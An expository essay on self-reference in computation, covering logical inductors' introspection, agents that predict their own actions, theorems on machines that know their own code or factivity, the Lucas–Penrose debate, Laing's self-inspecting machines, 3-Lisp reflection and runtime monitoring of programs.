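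A logical inductor can handle many cases of the halting problem. If an efficient program generates a list of machines that all halt, some perhaps after an extremely long time, the inductor learns the pattern, and by day n its probability that machine n halts is close to 1. If the machines provably never halt, this probability approaches 0. If they never halt but nobody can prove it, the inductor cannot become certain of this, but it still learns to assign a low probability to the claim that machine n will halt within any computable number of steps. This does not contradict Turing's theorem, because the guarantees concern long-run probabilities, not a correct answer in every case.

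The inductor's probabilities are computed, so the language also contains sentences about them, such as one stating that its probability for a certain sentence lies between 0.6 and 0.7 on day n. Garrabrant and colleagues prove an "introspection" theorem for sequences of such statements that an efficient program can generate. On day n, the inductor gives the statement a probability close to 1 if the probability it describes is clearly inside the interval, and close to 0 if it is clearly outside. As n grows, the error shrinks towards zero, and so does the margin around the ends of the interval where the theorem guarantees nothing.

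The inductor acquires this self-knowledge the same way it acquires its other beliefs. The traders' orders can depend on the day's prices, so if the inductor kept mispricing sentences about its own prices, a trader could make money from the mistake.

We can now give it a version of the contrarian, a sentence that states:

*On day n, the inductor's probability for this sentence is below 0.8.*

If the price on day n is 70 cents, the sentence is true and the share is worth $1, so traders want to buy. If the price is 90 cents, the sentence is false and the share is worth nothing, so they want to sell. Neither price can last as n grows. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the probability converges to 0.8, and that if the sentence uses any other fraction p between 0 and 1, the probability converges to p.

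On any particular day, the price is a definite number, so the sentence is either true or false. It is true if the price is even slightly below 80 cents and false if the price is 80 cents or more. After day n, someone with enough computing power can calculate the price and check. The traders cannot profit from the difference because their orders must change gradually with the price, so they cannot switch from buying to selling at exactly 80 cents.

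As a comparison, Garrabrant and colleagues imagine a friend with a very precise brain scanner. The friend asks how confident you are that, at ten o'clock tomorrow, your confidence in this very claim will be below 80 per cent. Becoming sure that the claim is true would make it false, because your confidence would then be too high, and becoming sure that it is false would likewise make it true. Your confidence should end up so close to 80 per cent that you can't tell which side the scanner will show.

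The inductor can thus estimate its own probability almost exactly but can't predict whether the sentence is true. The contrarian machine with threshold 0.8 likewise had its correct probability but couldn't predict its output. But the machine's output is random, while the inductor's price follows from a deterministic calculation that no efficient trader can do in time.

A logical inductor also trusts its later probabilities, within limits. Roughly, it gives a sentence a probability of at least 95 per cent, conditional on its later probability for that sentence being above 95 per cent. The exception is a paradoxical sentence, such as one stating that the inductor will later give it a probability below one half. In this case the inductor can correct for a predicted error in its later probability. It gives the sentence a probability near zero conditional on the later probability being exactly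 one half, but about one half conditional only on the later probability being extremely close to one half.

The algorithm takes an enormous amount of time because it searches for prices by brute force, and Garrabrant and colleagues describe it as "ultimately impractical". There is also no computable guarantee of how fast it learns. If a program could compute, for every provable sentence and every margin of error, the day after which the sentence's probability stays within that margin of 1, we could decide which sentences are provable, and no program can do that. The introspection theorem doesn't give a date either, so we cannot tell from it whether the inductor's beliefs about itself are accurate yet.

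### Agents that predict their own actions

More recent work builds self-prediction into the design of an agent. In the standard theory, an agent predicts how its environment will respond to its actions but treats itself as outside that environment. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) describes agents that predict both what they will observe and what they will do. Each of an agent's hypotheses describes a whole universe, including the agent, so the agent can be uncertain about itself in the same way as about the rest of the world.

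Predicting its own actions can change what an agent does. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do better if they cooperate than if they betray each other. If the players are copies of one program, an agent that predicts its own actions can treat its choice as evidence of what its copy will choose, which favours cooperation. Meulemans and colleagues consider this reasoning rational for agents that are part of the world they predict. Causal decision theorists disagree, arguing that a player's choice has no effect on the copy's choice, so betrayal is still better.

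An agent can learn the truth about its universe only if that universe is among its hypotheses. Researchers call this condition a *grain of truth*, and it is hard to meet. An agent that considers every universe a program could generate is not itself computable, so a universe that contains the agent is not among its hypotheses.

Meulemans and colleagues offer two solutions, both of which use an oracle. The first extends earlier work with reflective oracles. Their drawback is that when a machine might never halt, the oracle may divide the probability that it never halts between outputs 0 and 1 in any proportion.

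They therefore also define a new oracle, the reflective universal inductor, which answers questions about the agent's own predictions. These predictions combine the outputs of machines that can consult the same oracle, excluding any machine that never produces an output. The new oracle also has drawbacks. All agents that use it must start with the same prior probabilities, and they can consult it only a limited number of times per action, which limits how many steps ahead they can plan.

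Neither solution gives an agent that a computer could run exactly. It is also unclear how much either solution depends on self-prediction itself, since *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth* lists the general connection between self-prediction and the grain of truth as a question for further study.

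## A machine that knows its own code

The program from Kleene's theorem holds its own code in a variable, but nothing in the program states that the code is its own. If the variable held another program's code, the later instructions would use it in the same way. To ask whether a program can know which code is its own, we need one that makes statements, including statements about itself.

In *A Dichotomy in Machine Knowledge* (2011), the logician Samuel Alexander imagines asking a machine to list everything it knows in the language of arithmetic. The machine runs forever and keeps adding to its list. Some entries are ordinary arithmetic, such as "1 + 1 = 2", and others concern the machine's own knowledge, such as "I know that 1 + 1 = 2". The machine "knows" a statement if the statement appears on its list. This technical sense of the word differs from the one used for Kleene's program, which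 "knew" its code only in that a variable held it.

A machine has *factivity*, or is factive, if everything it knows is true. Alexander gives three simple cases:

- A machine that lists nothing is factive, because its list contains no false statement.
- A machine that lists every statement is not factive, because its list includes 0 = 1.
- A machine that lists exactly what follows from Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers, is factive but does not know that it is. Nothing in those axioms concerns the machine's knowledge.

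### The axioms of knowledge

We write KA for "the machine knows A" and A → B for "if A, then B". The philosopher Peter Koellner (2018), in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, I*, sets out four standard axioms for K:

| Axiom | In words |
|---|---|
| KA, for every logical truth A | The machine knows all of logic |
| K(A → B) → (KA → KB) | If it knows "if A, then B" and knows A, it knows B |
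| KA → A | If it knows A, then A is true (factivity) |
| KA → KKA | If it knows A, it knows that it knows A |

The system called epistemic arithmetic adds the axioms of Peano arithmetic, and also assumes that the machine knows every axiom in the system. The machine therefore knows its own factivity:

*K(KA → A), for every statement A.*

KA → A means that whatever the machine lists is true. K(KA → A) means that the machine also lists KA → A. A machine that lists only Peano arithmetic satisfies the first but not the second.

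We can express knowledge of one's code in the same way. Let e be the code of a program that lists statements. A machine knows that its code is e if

*K(KA ↔ e lists A), for every statement A,*

where ↔ means "exactly when". For each statement, the machine's list includes the claim that the machine knows it exactly when program e lists it.

Both properties are weaker than they may sound. The machine lists "if I know A, then A" separately for each of infinitely many statements A, but it need not list the single statement "everything I know is true". No physical machine could satisfy the first axiom, however. Koellner points out that most logical truths have more symbols than the observable universe has particles.

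### Why the machine cannot know both

By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent theory cannot prove its own consistency if it includes Peano arithmetic and a program can list its axioms. We can express this consistency in arithmetic as the claim that no proof from the theory's axioms ends in 0 = 1.

Suppose that a machine knows its own factivity and also knows that its code is e. It can then reason as follows:

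1. If I know that 0 = 1, then 0 = 1.
2. But 0 does not equal 1, so I do not know that 0 = 1.
3. I know exactly what program e lists, so program e never lists 0 = 1.

The third statement expresses the consistency of the machine's own list. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, any machine that lists this statement is inconsistent. Since everything follows from a contradiction, such a machine also lists 0 = 1, which is false, so it is not factive.

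In 1955 Martin Löb proved a more general theorem. If a theory proves "if A is provable in this theory, then A", it also proves A. Gödel's second theorem is the case where A is 0 = 1. The statement "if 0 = 1 is provable, then 0 = 1" amounts to saying that 0 = 1 is not provable, and a theory that proves this also proves 0 = 1, so it is inconsistent.

Both theorems rely on three properties of provability, which Cheng (2019), in *Gödel's incompleteness theorem and the Anti-Mechanist Argument*, calls the Hilbert–Bernays–Löb derivability conditions. If a theory proves A, it proves that A is provable. It proves that whatever follows from provable statements by a logical step is provable. It also proves that if A is provable, it is provable that A is provable. The axioms for K give it the same properties, but they also include factivity, which no consistent theory can prove in general about its own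 provability.

Knowledge and provability therefore obey different logics. The axioms for K correspond to the logic S4. As *Mechanizing Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems and Provability Logic* (2026) recounts, Gödel noticed early on that one can treat provability as an operator like K, but his second theorem implies that provability in a fixed system does not satisfy S4. Robert Solovay later proved that its logic is exactly GL, which has Löb's theorem in place of factivity. If a machine knew both its code and its factivity, a single list of statements would have to obey both logics.

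Alexander also gives a direct proof that doesn't use Gödel's second theorem. Gödel's methods let us write a statement D, in the language of arithmetic, that is equivalent to "program e does not list D". A machine that knows its code and its factivity can then reason as follows:

1. D is true exactly when program e does not list D.
2. I know D exactly when program e lists D.
3. So I know D exactly when D is false.
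4. If D were false, I would know D, and then D would be true. So D is true.

The machine knows everything that this reasoning uses, so D goes on its list. But by line 3, if the machine knows D, then D is false, so the machine has contradicted itself.

The statement D resembles the contrarian program, which did the opposite of whatever a predictor forecast. But here a contradiction arises only because the machine can repeat line 4, which requires it to know its own factivity. A factive machine that knows its code but not its factivity stops at line 3. We can finish the reasoning from outside and conclude that D is true, but the machine never lists D.

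William Reinhardt was the first to prove, in the mid-1980s, that the two kinds of self-knowledge conflict. Logicians often summarise his result as "a machine cannot know its own code", which omits the condition that the machine also knows its own factivity. Alexander points out that Reinhardt's system includes this condition without listing it separately, because the machine is taken to know every axiom in the system.

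### Why K is not a property of numbers

The statement "I do not know this statement" is simpler, and it seems to cause trouble even for a machine that doesn't know its own code. Only true statements can be known, so if the machine knew this one, it would be true, and the machine would not know it. The machine therefore doesn't know the statement, which makes it true. But the machine can follow this argument, so it does know the statement. Philosophers call this the Knower paradox. Wolfgang Schwarz uses it to object to arguments about what human mathematicians can know, because they assume that we can reason coherently about our own knowledge.

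The axioms for K avoid the paradox by restricting what we can write. Gödel's method makes statements refer to themselves through code numbers. In epistemic arithmetic, K applies to a statement, not to its code number, so the method cannot produce "I do not know this statement". Koellner notes that if K were a property of numbers, axioms like these would be inconsistent.

A machine that knows its code loses this protection. "Program e lists the statement with number n" is an ordinary claim about numbers, and the machine knows that this claim is equivalent to its knowing the statement. The statement D is therefore the Knower paradox, expressed in terms of program e.

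### Knowing that one is some program

Reinhardt distinguished three claims a mechanist could make. In the table, "K = e" means the machine knows everything program e lists and nothing else, and "∃e" means "there is a program e such that".

| Claim | In words | Compatible with the axioms for K? |
|---|---|---|
| ∃e (K = e) | I am some program | Yes (Reinhardt) |
| K∃e (K = e) | I know that I am some program | Yes (Carlson) |
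| ∃e K(K = e) | There is a program that I know I am | No (Reinhardt) |

The second and third claims differ only in the order of two symbols. Someone watching a fair lottery can know that one of the tickets will win without knowing which. Similarly, a machine may know that some program lists exactly what the machine knows, but be unable to say which program it is.

Reinhardt conjectured that the second claim was consistent with the axioms, and Timothy Carlson proved the conjecture in *Knowledge, machines, and the consistency of Reinhardt's strong mechanistic thesis* (2000). The difficulty is easier to see if we start with a machine that knows only its factivity.

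A machine can list everything that follows from the axioms of epistemic arithmetic. Proving that the listed statements are true seems circular, because the truth of "if I know A, then A" depends on what the machine knows, which depends in turn on the axioms. Alexander, who streamlines earlier proofs by Carlson and Stewart Shapiro, avoids the circle by temporarily giving K a stricter meaning: KA holds if A follows from the axioms and is also true. Because A is shorter than KA, we can settle which statements are true in order of length. Factivity now holds by definition, and the other axioms are easy to check. Since all the axioms are true, everything that follows from them is true as well, so the requirement that A be true is redundant. KA therefore holds exactly when the machine lists A, which means that the machine is factive and knows that it is factive.

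The method fails when we add the axiom "some program lists what I know". A program can list the statements that follow from the axioms, but it isn't clear that any program can list exactly those that are also true. We could check the new axiom if we knew that everything that follows from the axioms is true, but we can establish that only after checking all the axioms, including the new one.

Carlson escaped this circle by dividing K into many operators, which *Fast-collapsing theories* (Alexander 2013) explains as "knowledge after time α". A claim about what the machine knows at one time may refer to what it knew at earlier times, so no claim depends on itself. The times are ordinals, which continue the count past all the whole numbers with ω, ω + 1, and so on. Carlson showed that the knowledge eventually "collapses", meaning that at certain times the machine knows a statement about earlier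 times exactly when it knows that statement at the next such time. Erasing the time labels then gives a single K that satisfies all the axioms.

Carlson needs ordinals up to ε₀·ω, where ε₀ is larger than every ordinal in the series ω, ω^ω, ω^(ω^ω), and so on. Alexander needs only ω·ω, which is much smaller, but his theorem is weaker. For example, he has to give up the axiom that if the machine knows A, it knows that it knows A.

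Carlson's machine knows that it does not know 0 = 1, but it cannot turn this into a claim about a particular program, so it does not have the proof of consistency that Gödel ruled out. Another of Reinhardt's theorems makes the limit precise. If the machine knows, for each statement, that it knows the statement only if theory F proves it, then the machine cannot know that F is consistent.

### Alexander's machine

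In *A machine that knows its own code*, Alexander (2013) instead gives up knowledge of factivity. His construction uses Kleene's recursion theorem and, in outline, has four steps.

1. *Write axioms about an arbitrary program.* For each number n, let Σ(n) be a set of axioms that contains Peano arithmetic, the axioms for K except factivity, and the claim "I know A exactly when program n lists A" for every A. Σ(n) also contains KA whenever it contains A, so the machine knows its own axioms.
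2. *Turn the axioms into a program.* An algorithm f takes n and returns a program f(n) that lists everything that follows from Σ(n). For most n, the axioms describe the wrong program, since n and f(n) list different things.
3. *Find a number for which the description is correct.* By the recursion theorem, there is an n for which programs n and f(n) produce the same list. For this n, program n lists exactly what follows from Σ(n). Its list includes the claim that it knows exactly what program n lists, and this claim is true.
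4. *Check that the machine is factive.* We read KA as "A follows from Σ(n)" and verify the axioms one group at a time. They are all true on this reading, so everything that follows from them is true.

The machine is therefore factive, although factivity isn't among its axioms. Because it also knows exactly which program it is, Reinhardt's theorem implies that it cannot know that it is factive.

Löb's theorem limits what the machine can know about its own reliability. The machine knows that K matches what program n lists, so on its list K behaves like provability from its own axioms. It therefore lists "if I know A, then A" only when it lists A. For example, it lists this sentence when A is 1 + 1 = 2 but not when A is 0 = 1, so it cannot rule out that it knows 0 = 1. Carlson's machine can rule this out, but it doesn't know which program it is.

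If we add factivity to Σ(n) anyway, the recursion theorem still provides a suitable n, because it works for every algorithm f. But the new axioms are inconsistent, so the machine lists every statement. It is wrong about its factivity but still right about its code, since it "knows" every A and program n lists every A.

*Self-referential theories* (Alexander, 2020) constructs families of truthful machines in which each machine knows the code of every machine, including its own, and the factivity of every machine below it in a fixed order. The second machine in such a family therefore knows both the code and the factivity of the first, while the first cannot know both about itself.

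Two machines that know both codes cannot each know that the other is factive. Suppose they did. The first machine can work out from the second one's code that the second lists "if the first machine knows A, then A". Since the first knows that the second is factive, it concludes that it is factive itself. It then knows both its own code and its own factivity, which leads to the same contradiction as before.

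### Printing a text and claiming it

A quine prints its whole code, which these theorems allow. Its output makes no claims about itself that could be true or false. Carlson's machine could print its code too. By Kleene's theorem, we can build a program that produces the same list of statements as his machine but first assembles its own code in a register. Because the list is unchanged, it still doesn't include a statement identifying the program that produces it, even though that program's code is in the register.

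The machine could also prove many facts about that program, such as that the program lists 1 + 1 = 2 within a certain number of steps. But the machine cannot list the statement "this program lists exactly what I know". Similarly, a person with amnesia might learn every fact in an accurate biography of themselves without realizing that it describes them.

We could add an instruction that takes the code from the register and puts the missing statements on the list. The program would then assert which code generates its knowledge, as Alexander's does, and it could remain truthful only if it did not know its own factivity.

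Alexander's machine knows less about its own code than a quine prints. The statement "I know A exactly when program n lists A" concerns only what program n lists. Many different programs produce the same list, and the statement would be equally true if the machine were running one of them instead. It identifies a program that generates the machine's knowledge, but doesn't establish that the machine is running that program's exact text.

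### Lucas, Penrose and Benacerraf

These results bear on an old dispute about whether the human mind is a machine. In 1961 the philosopher John Lucas argued that Gödel's theorem shows it isn't. If someone presents a program that supposedly lists every mathematical truth Lucas can know, Gödel's method produces a statement that the program, if consistent, never lists. Lucas argues that he can see this statement is true, and he concludes that he is not that program. His argument is attractive because it works on any program his opponent chooses.

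But to see that the statement is true, Lucas has to know that the program is consistent. Koellner gives the example of Peano arithmetic with the Riemann hypothesis, an unsolved problem about prime numbers, added as an axiom. This system is consistent only if the hypothesis is true, so Lucas would have to solve the problem to find out whether Gödel's method yields a true statement here.

Cheng discusses a result from Stanisław Krajewski's work on the dispute, which implies that no program could reliably do what Lucas claims to do. Suppose a program, given any consistent machine, outputs a statement that the machine doesn't list. Its outputs, taken together, are inconsistent. If they were consistent, a machine that listed them and everything that follows from them would also be consistent, and the program's output for that machine would be both on the machine's list and missing from it. This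 doesn't refute Lucas, who denies that he is a program, but it shows that Gödel's method alone doesn't provide a reliable reply to every machine.

The physicist Roger Penrose revived the argument in 1989. His best point is that human mathematicians do not rely on a "knowably sound" algorithm, meaning one they could know to produce only truths. Koellner shows that a version of this follows from the axioms for K. *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*, David Chalmers's 1995 review of Penrose's second book on the subject, sets out the reasoning in three steps: we know that we are sound; we know that system F captures our reasoning; so we know that F is sound. The conclusion is impossible if F captures our reasoning, so one of the first two claims must be false.

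This does not rule out that we are machines. In 1967 the philosopher Paul Benacerraf suggested that a person might be a Turing machine without being able to know which one, which would make the second claim false. Carlson's theorem confirms that this is consistent, even for a mind that knows it is some machine. Alexander's machine shows that the first claim could be false instead, since a mind could be sound and know exactly which machine it is without knowing that it is sound. Gödel had already described both possibilities in conversation with the logician Hao Wang.

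The theorems do not show that the mind *is* a machine either, since a claim can be consistent with the axioms for K and still be false. Gödel was convinced that the mind surpasses every machine, but he claimed to have proved only that either it does or it can never prove some mathematical truths. Koellner derives this either-or claim from axioms for knowledge, arithmetic and truth, and uses Carlson's theorem to show that no argument from the same axioms can establish that the mind isn't a machine. Lucas and Penrose therefore need further assumptions. Penrose's later argument requires a notion of truth that applies to statements about truth, and Koellner examines that argument in the second part of his study.

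All sides in this dispute are also discussing an idealised mind that never makes mistakes and knows every truth of logic. Real mathematicians publish false proofs and withdraw them, so it is unclear which statements we would attribute to them, or whether those statements would all be true. Their mistakes make the claim "we know that we are sound" doubtful even without Gödel's theorem.

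## Systems that inspect themselves while they run

A quine prints its code from a string that a programmer prepared, and a totally introspective program calculates its trace from its code. Neither examines the machine it is running on, so its self-description could stay the same even if an accident changed part of that machine. Other systems describe themselves by inspection, so their descriptions can include accidental changes, but the inspection has to happen inside the system being described.

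### Laing's self-inspecting machines

Richard Laing, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan, published a design for a system that inspects itself while it runs in *Automaton introspection* (1976). His machines are strings of simple components, which he compared to large biological molecules. According to *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, two strings touch at one point and slide along each other. Where they touch, a component of one string can change the state of a component of the other, much as a Turing machine writes on its tape.

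One of Laing's machines reproduces without having a description of itself at the start. It has a constructor, a destroyer that takes strings apart, and a built-in routine for making inspection equipment. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* gives the procedure, which runs as follows in outline:

1. The built-in routine makes an analyser and some helper machines.
2. The analyser moves along the original machine and identifies its components.
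3. The helpers use this information to build an emitter, a string that produces a description of the original machine.
4. Destroyers remove the emitter, the analyser and the helpers.
5. The original machine's constructor reads the description and builds a copy of the machine.
6. The original machine's destroyer removes the description.

An old objection to self-inspection is that the inspecting part of a machine can't inspect itself. *Theoretical Background*, a chapter of a NASA study on automation in space, suggests that several inspecting parts could share the work. Laing's machine instead uses a temporary analyser, which the description can leave out. The description does include the routine that makes analysers, so the new machine can make its own.

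The machine therefore starts with instructions for making the analyser and its helpers, but no description of the whole machine. In his dissertation, *Automation self-reference*, Laing (1977) also confirmed Burks's conjecture that a machine can obtain its complete structural description by self-inspection and store, in a proper part of itself, enough information to recover that description. This escapes Royce's regress because the stored information doesn't have to match the machine piece by piece.

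Von Neumann's automaton builds its offspring from a stored tape. If an accident changes one of its working parts but not the tape, and the automaton can still reproduce, the offspring has the original part. Similarly, the Python quine's output left out the comment that we added only to its second line. The offspring of Laing's machine has the changed part, because the analyser reads the parts that are actually there.

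Inspection is therefore better for finding out what a machine is like now, but worse for preserving its design. A machine with both a stored description and one made by inspection can compare them, which the NASA chapter proposes as a basis for self-diagnosis and repair. But the comparison doesn't show which description to follow, since the damage could be in the stored description rather than the working parts.

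A machine also needs access to all its parts. A machine in von Neumann's grid lacks this access because it has no general way to find out what state a given cell is in. Freitas and Merkle report that inspection is harder when a machine is more complex or can't stay still while the analyser works. They also quote the engineer Friedman, who can't see how sensors could reach the internal structure of a machine made of enormous numbers of molecules.

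*Toward Self-Replication of Robot Control Circuitry by Self-Inspection* describes a small-scale physical prototype in which a transistor circuit controls a robot. The robot assembles a copy of the circuit, guided by observations of the circuit's layout rather than stored instructions for building it. Because the robot copies only its control circuit, it avoids most of the problem of access.

### Programs that receive their own state

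Laing's analyser reads a machine's structure, which corresponds to a program's code. A program that inspects its own run has to read something that changes at every step. In *Reflection and Semantics in Lisp*, Brian Cantwell Smith describes 3-Lisp, a programming language he designed so that a program can pause, receive its current state as data, change that state and resume.

As the 3-Lisp interpreter runs a program, it keeps track of the expression it is working on, the *environment* (the values of the variables) and the *continuation* (what the program still has to do with the expression's value). In the sum 11 + y, for example, the continuation of y is "add this to 11 and carry on". Together, these three serve as a configuration.

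A programmer can define *reflective procedures*, which receive this information as ordinary data. Smith gives several short examples.

| Procedure | What it does with the state | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| `THREE` | passes 3 to the continuation | `(+ 11 (three))` gives 14 |
| `BOUND` | looks for a variable in the environment and passes the answer to the continuation | the program learns whether the variable has a value |
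| `QUIT` | ignores the continuation and returns | the rest of the computation never happens |

Another of his examples replaces one continuation with another. In ordinary notation, the program is:

```
2 + catch(3 × (4 / (if x = 1 then punt(15) else x − 1)))
```

If x is 3, the program calculates 4/2, multiplies by 3 and adds 2, which gives 8. If x is 1, it would have to divide by zero, so it calls `punt` instead. The continuation at that point is "divide 4 by this, multiply by 3, then add the result to 2". But `catch` has saved the continuation from outside its brackets, which is "add this to 2". The procedure `punt` passes 15 to the saved continuation, and the program outputs 17.

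Many languages have `catch` built in, but a 3-Lisp programmer can define it in a few lines, along with the conditional `IF` and other constructs that are usually part of a language.

### Causal connection

Smith requires a reflective system to have a description of itself that is both correct and *causally connected* to the system in both directions. The description must follow the system's state, and changes to the description must change the system. He compares this to a magic kingdom in which every cake automatically produces its recipe and every recipe automatically produces its cake.

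He also imagines someone who capsizes a canoe in rapids and swims ashore to work out what went wrong. A general description of themselves would be useless, because they need to know what they were doing when the canoe tipped over. Working out a better technique would also be useless unless it changed how they paddled afterwards.

We can apply both halves of the requirement to the systems so far.

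| System | Does the description follow the actual state? | Do changes to the description change the system? |
|---|---|---|
| Quine | No, the programmer has to keep them in agreement | No |
| Totally introspective program | Only if the machine runs without faults | No |
| Laing's machine | Yes, at the time of inspection | No, but they change its offspring |
| 3-Lisp program | Yes, for the environment and continuation | Yes |

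Demers and Malenfant (1995), in *Reflection in logic, functional and object-oriented programming*, point out that the connection comes "for free" when the interpreter runs the program from the same data that describe it, so the description always matches what runs. They also use "introspection" for observing one's state and "intercession" for changing it. By this definition, Cutland's "totally introspective" program does not introspect, since it never observes its state.

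### The tower of interpreters

A reflective procedure could easily interfere with what it inspects. If it ran in the ordinary way, its variables would go into the environment it was examining, and its unfinished work into the continuation. Demers and Malenfant call this problem introspective overlap. Programmers who write debuggers, the tools for finding faults in running programs, have the same problem and must work carefully around the debugger's own data.

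Smith's solution is to run a reflective procedure as part of the interpreter, one level above the program that called it. The program's state then does not change while the procedure examines it, and the procedure keeps its own variables elsewhere. But the interpreter is also a 3-Lisp program, and a reflective procedure can call a second one to inspect the interpreter's state. The second procedure needs an interpreter at the next level up, and so on without end.

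The user's program is at level 0, the interpreter that runs it is at level 1, and the interpreter that runs that interpreter is at level 2. All the levels use the same language, but each has its own environment and continuation. If a program at level 0 calls `QUIT`, the interpreter at level 1 stops, and level 2 waits for the user's next command. The user can then start a new level and number it 2,001, because the numbers are only labels.

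No computer can run infinitely many interpreters. Jim des Rivières and Smith (1984), in *The Implementation of Procedurally Reflective Languages*, explain why it doesn't have to. Above a certain level, each interpreter is only running a copy of the same interpreter code, and they call such a level "boring". A program's *degree of introspection* is the number of the highest level that isn't boring:

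- An ordinary program has degree 1, because level 1 has to run the user's code and every level above runs only interpreter code.
- A program that calls a reflective procedure has degree 2, because some of the user's code now runs at level 1.
- If the reflective procedure calls another to inspect the interpreter, the degree is 3.

If a conventional implementation runs programs of degree 1, we can run a program of degree 2 by putting one copy of the interpreter between the implementation and the program. A program of degree n needs n − 1 copies. We usually can't tell the degree in advance, but we can start with no copies and restart with one more whenever the program needs it. This eventually works for every program with a finite degree. A program whose degree keeps rising never finishes, like a recursive procedure that always calls itself.

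Starting again wastes work, so des Rivières and Smith avoid it. When a program calls a reflective procedure, the implementation works out what state the next interpreter would be in if it had been running from the beginning, and creates the interpreter in that state. This is possible because each level runs the one below it, so neighbouring levels are closely related.

Each extra level slows the program down. If every interpreted step takes ten real steps, 1,000 steps of the user's program take 10,000 with one intermediate copy of the interpreter and 100,000 with two. The implementation should therefore also remove levels when they are no longer needed. Removing a level safely is harder than adding one, because user code that ran there may have left something that takes effect later. The implementation has to save the level's state so that it can recreate the level when necessary.

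The complete implementation takes about 50 lines of 2-Lisp, Smith's earlier language without reflection. The higher interpreter's data may not exist until a program requests them, so the description is correct, and causally connected to the run, only if the implementation constructs it correctly.

Some kinds of reflection don't need the tower. Demers and Malenfant recount that Daniel Friedman and Mitchell Wand first built a language, Brown, that gives programs access to their environment and continuation without a tower. Friedman and Wand later modelled the tower using a single active interpreter and a list of continuations for the levels above.

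### Does access to one's code add computing power?

3-Lisp can compute only functions that 2-Lisp can also compute, because we can implement 3-Lisp in 2-Lisp. This is true even though a 3-Lisp program seems able to do things that ordinary programs can't.

Moss proves the corresponding result for a much simpler language, *Reflective 1#*, his extension of 1# with an instruction that writes out the running program's text. That instruction, a 1 followed by six # symbols, is by itself a program that prints its own code, although it breaks the usual rules for quines.

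Moss shows that for every program in the reflective language, some ordinary 1# program computes the same partial function. The proof has two steps:

1. Write a universal program for the reflective language in ordinary 1#. It receives the text of a reflective program x as an input and carries out x's run. When x reaches the extra instruction, the universal program adds the text of x to the simulated register R1. It can do this because it already has that text.
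2. Use specialisation to fix the universal program's first input at x. The result is an ordinary program that does what x does.

The new program computes the same function but does not report on itself. If x is the seven-symbol program, its ordinary counterpart prints the seven symbols of x's code. To get an ordinary program that prints its own code, we still need the construction in Kleene's theorem or something like it.

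The extra instruction is still convenient because it lets Moss prove Kleene's theorem more simply for the reflective language. The program obtains its text with one instruction and then passes it to the universal program. Reflection in 3-Lisp is even more convenient. In an ordinary language, a programmer who wants access to continuations has to write the program to pass them explicitly from the start. A 3-Lisp programmer can leave the continuation implicit and ask for it only when something unexpected happens.

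### An executor and a director

We can also avoid introspective overlap by giving the inspection to a separate program. In his University of Utah thesis, *The Many Faces of Introspection* (1992), Rok Sosic designs an "introspective computer" with two parts. The *executor* can run any program. The *director* receives a stream of events that describe what the executor is doing, and it can also stop the executor and examine or change the executor's state.

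Each event records a change, not the complete state. When P runs on inputs 1,000 and 0, R1 never changes and R2 changes a thousand times. A stream of changes can leave out R1 after the start, whereas a full trace repeats it in all 3,002 configurations. Sosic's hardest decision was what to count as an event. Monitoring tools often record events such as function calls, but these may not describe everything a program does, so he chose machine instructions as the events.

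Producing and analysing the stream in software slows the executor down, and Sosic considers real-time operation impossible with software alone. He therefore proposes hardware with separate processors for the executor and the director. Even then, the analysis takes time, so the executor may be several steps past an important event by the time the director finds it.

To deal with this delay, the computer can store a history of the information needed to run the executor backwards. If an instruction changes R2 from 4 to 5, the history records that R2 used to be 4. But if a processor carries out a billion instructions a second and the history needs eight bytes for each, the history grows by eight gigabytes every second. Running backwards also can't undo effects outside the computer, such as a message that someone has already read.

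The director can save time by setting a filter that discards uninteresting events, but it must specify in advance which events are interesting and may miss faults the filter wasn't set up to catch.

In Sosic's example, the director detects an infinite loop by comparing the executor's present state with earlier ones. Sosic defines an infinite loop as a run that returns to an earlier state without reading new input in between. Since the same state always leads to the same next step, the executor will repeat the cycle forever.

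A program that monitors itself can't detect a loop in its own complete state. When the whole program returns to an earlier state, its monitoring part does too, so it has no record of the earlier visit and can't raise an alarm that it didn't raise the first time. If it kept a growing list of past states, the list would be part of its state, and the state would never repeat.

The director doesn't solve the halting problem, because a program can run forever without repeating a state, as P does on inputs 0 and 1. In a machine with fixed memory and no new input, every endless run eventually repeats a state, but a memory of only 1,000 bits has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible states.

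Valitutti and Trautteur (2017), in *Providing Self-Aware Systems with Reflexivity*, put a similar division inside one interpreter. At each step, the interpreter runs an instruction of the observed program and retrieves that instruction's code. It then runs the instruction again in a second process, along with extra instructions that inspect the observed program's code. They built a small prototype by modifying a Lisp interpreter, but leave open how efficient the method can be for complex programs. The prototype's observing process doesn't yet modify the observed one, so the prototype has only half of the causal connection that Smith requires.

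### What a finite record can show

At any moment, a monitor has only a finite record of the run. What it can conclude depends on the requirement it is checking.

Suppose P runs on inputs 1,000 and 0, and we require that R2 never exceed 3. P adds 1 to R2 every three steps, and R2 reaches 4 at step 11. A record of the first 11 steps shows the violation, and nothing later can undo it. Computer scientists call a requirement like this, that something bad never happens, a *safety* property.

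Now suppose we require that P eventually stop. This is a *liveness* property, a requirement that something good eventually happens. Suppose also that the monitor records only the number of the next instruction. On inputs 0 and 1, it records 1, 2, 3, 1, 2, 3 and so on forever. On inputs 2,000,000 and 0, it records the same sequence for the first 6,000,000 steps, and then P stops at the next step. After a million steps, the monitor has the same record in both cases, although P meets the requirement only in the second.

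Adding a deadline turns the requirement into one that a monitor can check. If P must stop within 1,000 steps, the monitor can report a violation if P is still running after step 1,000. On inputs 1,000 and 0, that report would be correct even though P eventually stops after 3,001 steps.

| Requirement | Can a finite record of an unfinished run show a violation? | Can it show that the run meets the requirement? |
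|---|---|---|
| X never happens | Yes, once X has happened | No |
| X eventually happens | No | Yes, once X has happened |
| X happens within 1,000 steps | Yes, at the deadline | Yes, once X has happened in time |

These answers assume that the monitor has only the record. If it also has the code, it may be able to prove more, as we did for P on inputs 0 and 1. Sosic's director can likewise infer from a repeated state that the run will never end, because it also uses the rule that equal states have equal successors, which the record alone doesn't supply.

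A record without violations doesn't show what P would do on other inputs. If a filter discarded the changes to R2, the record doesn't even show that R2 stayed below 4 in this run.

### Who monitors the monitor?

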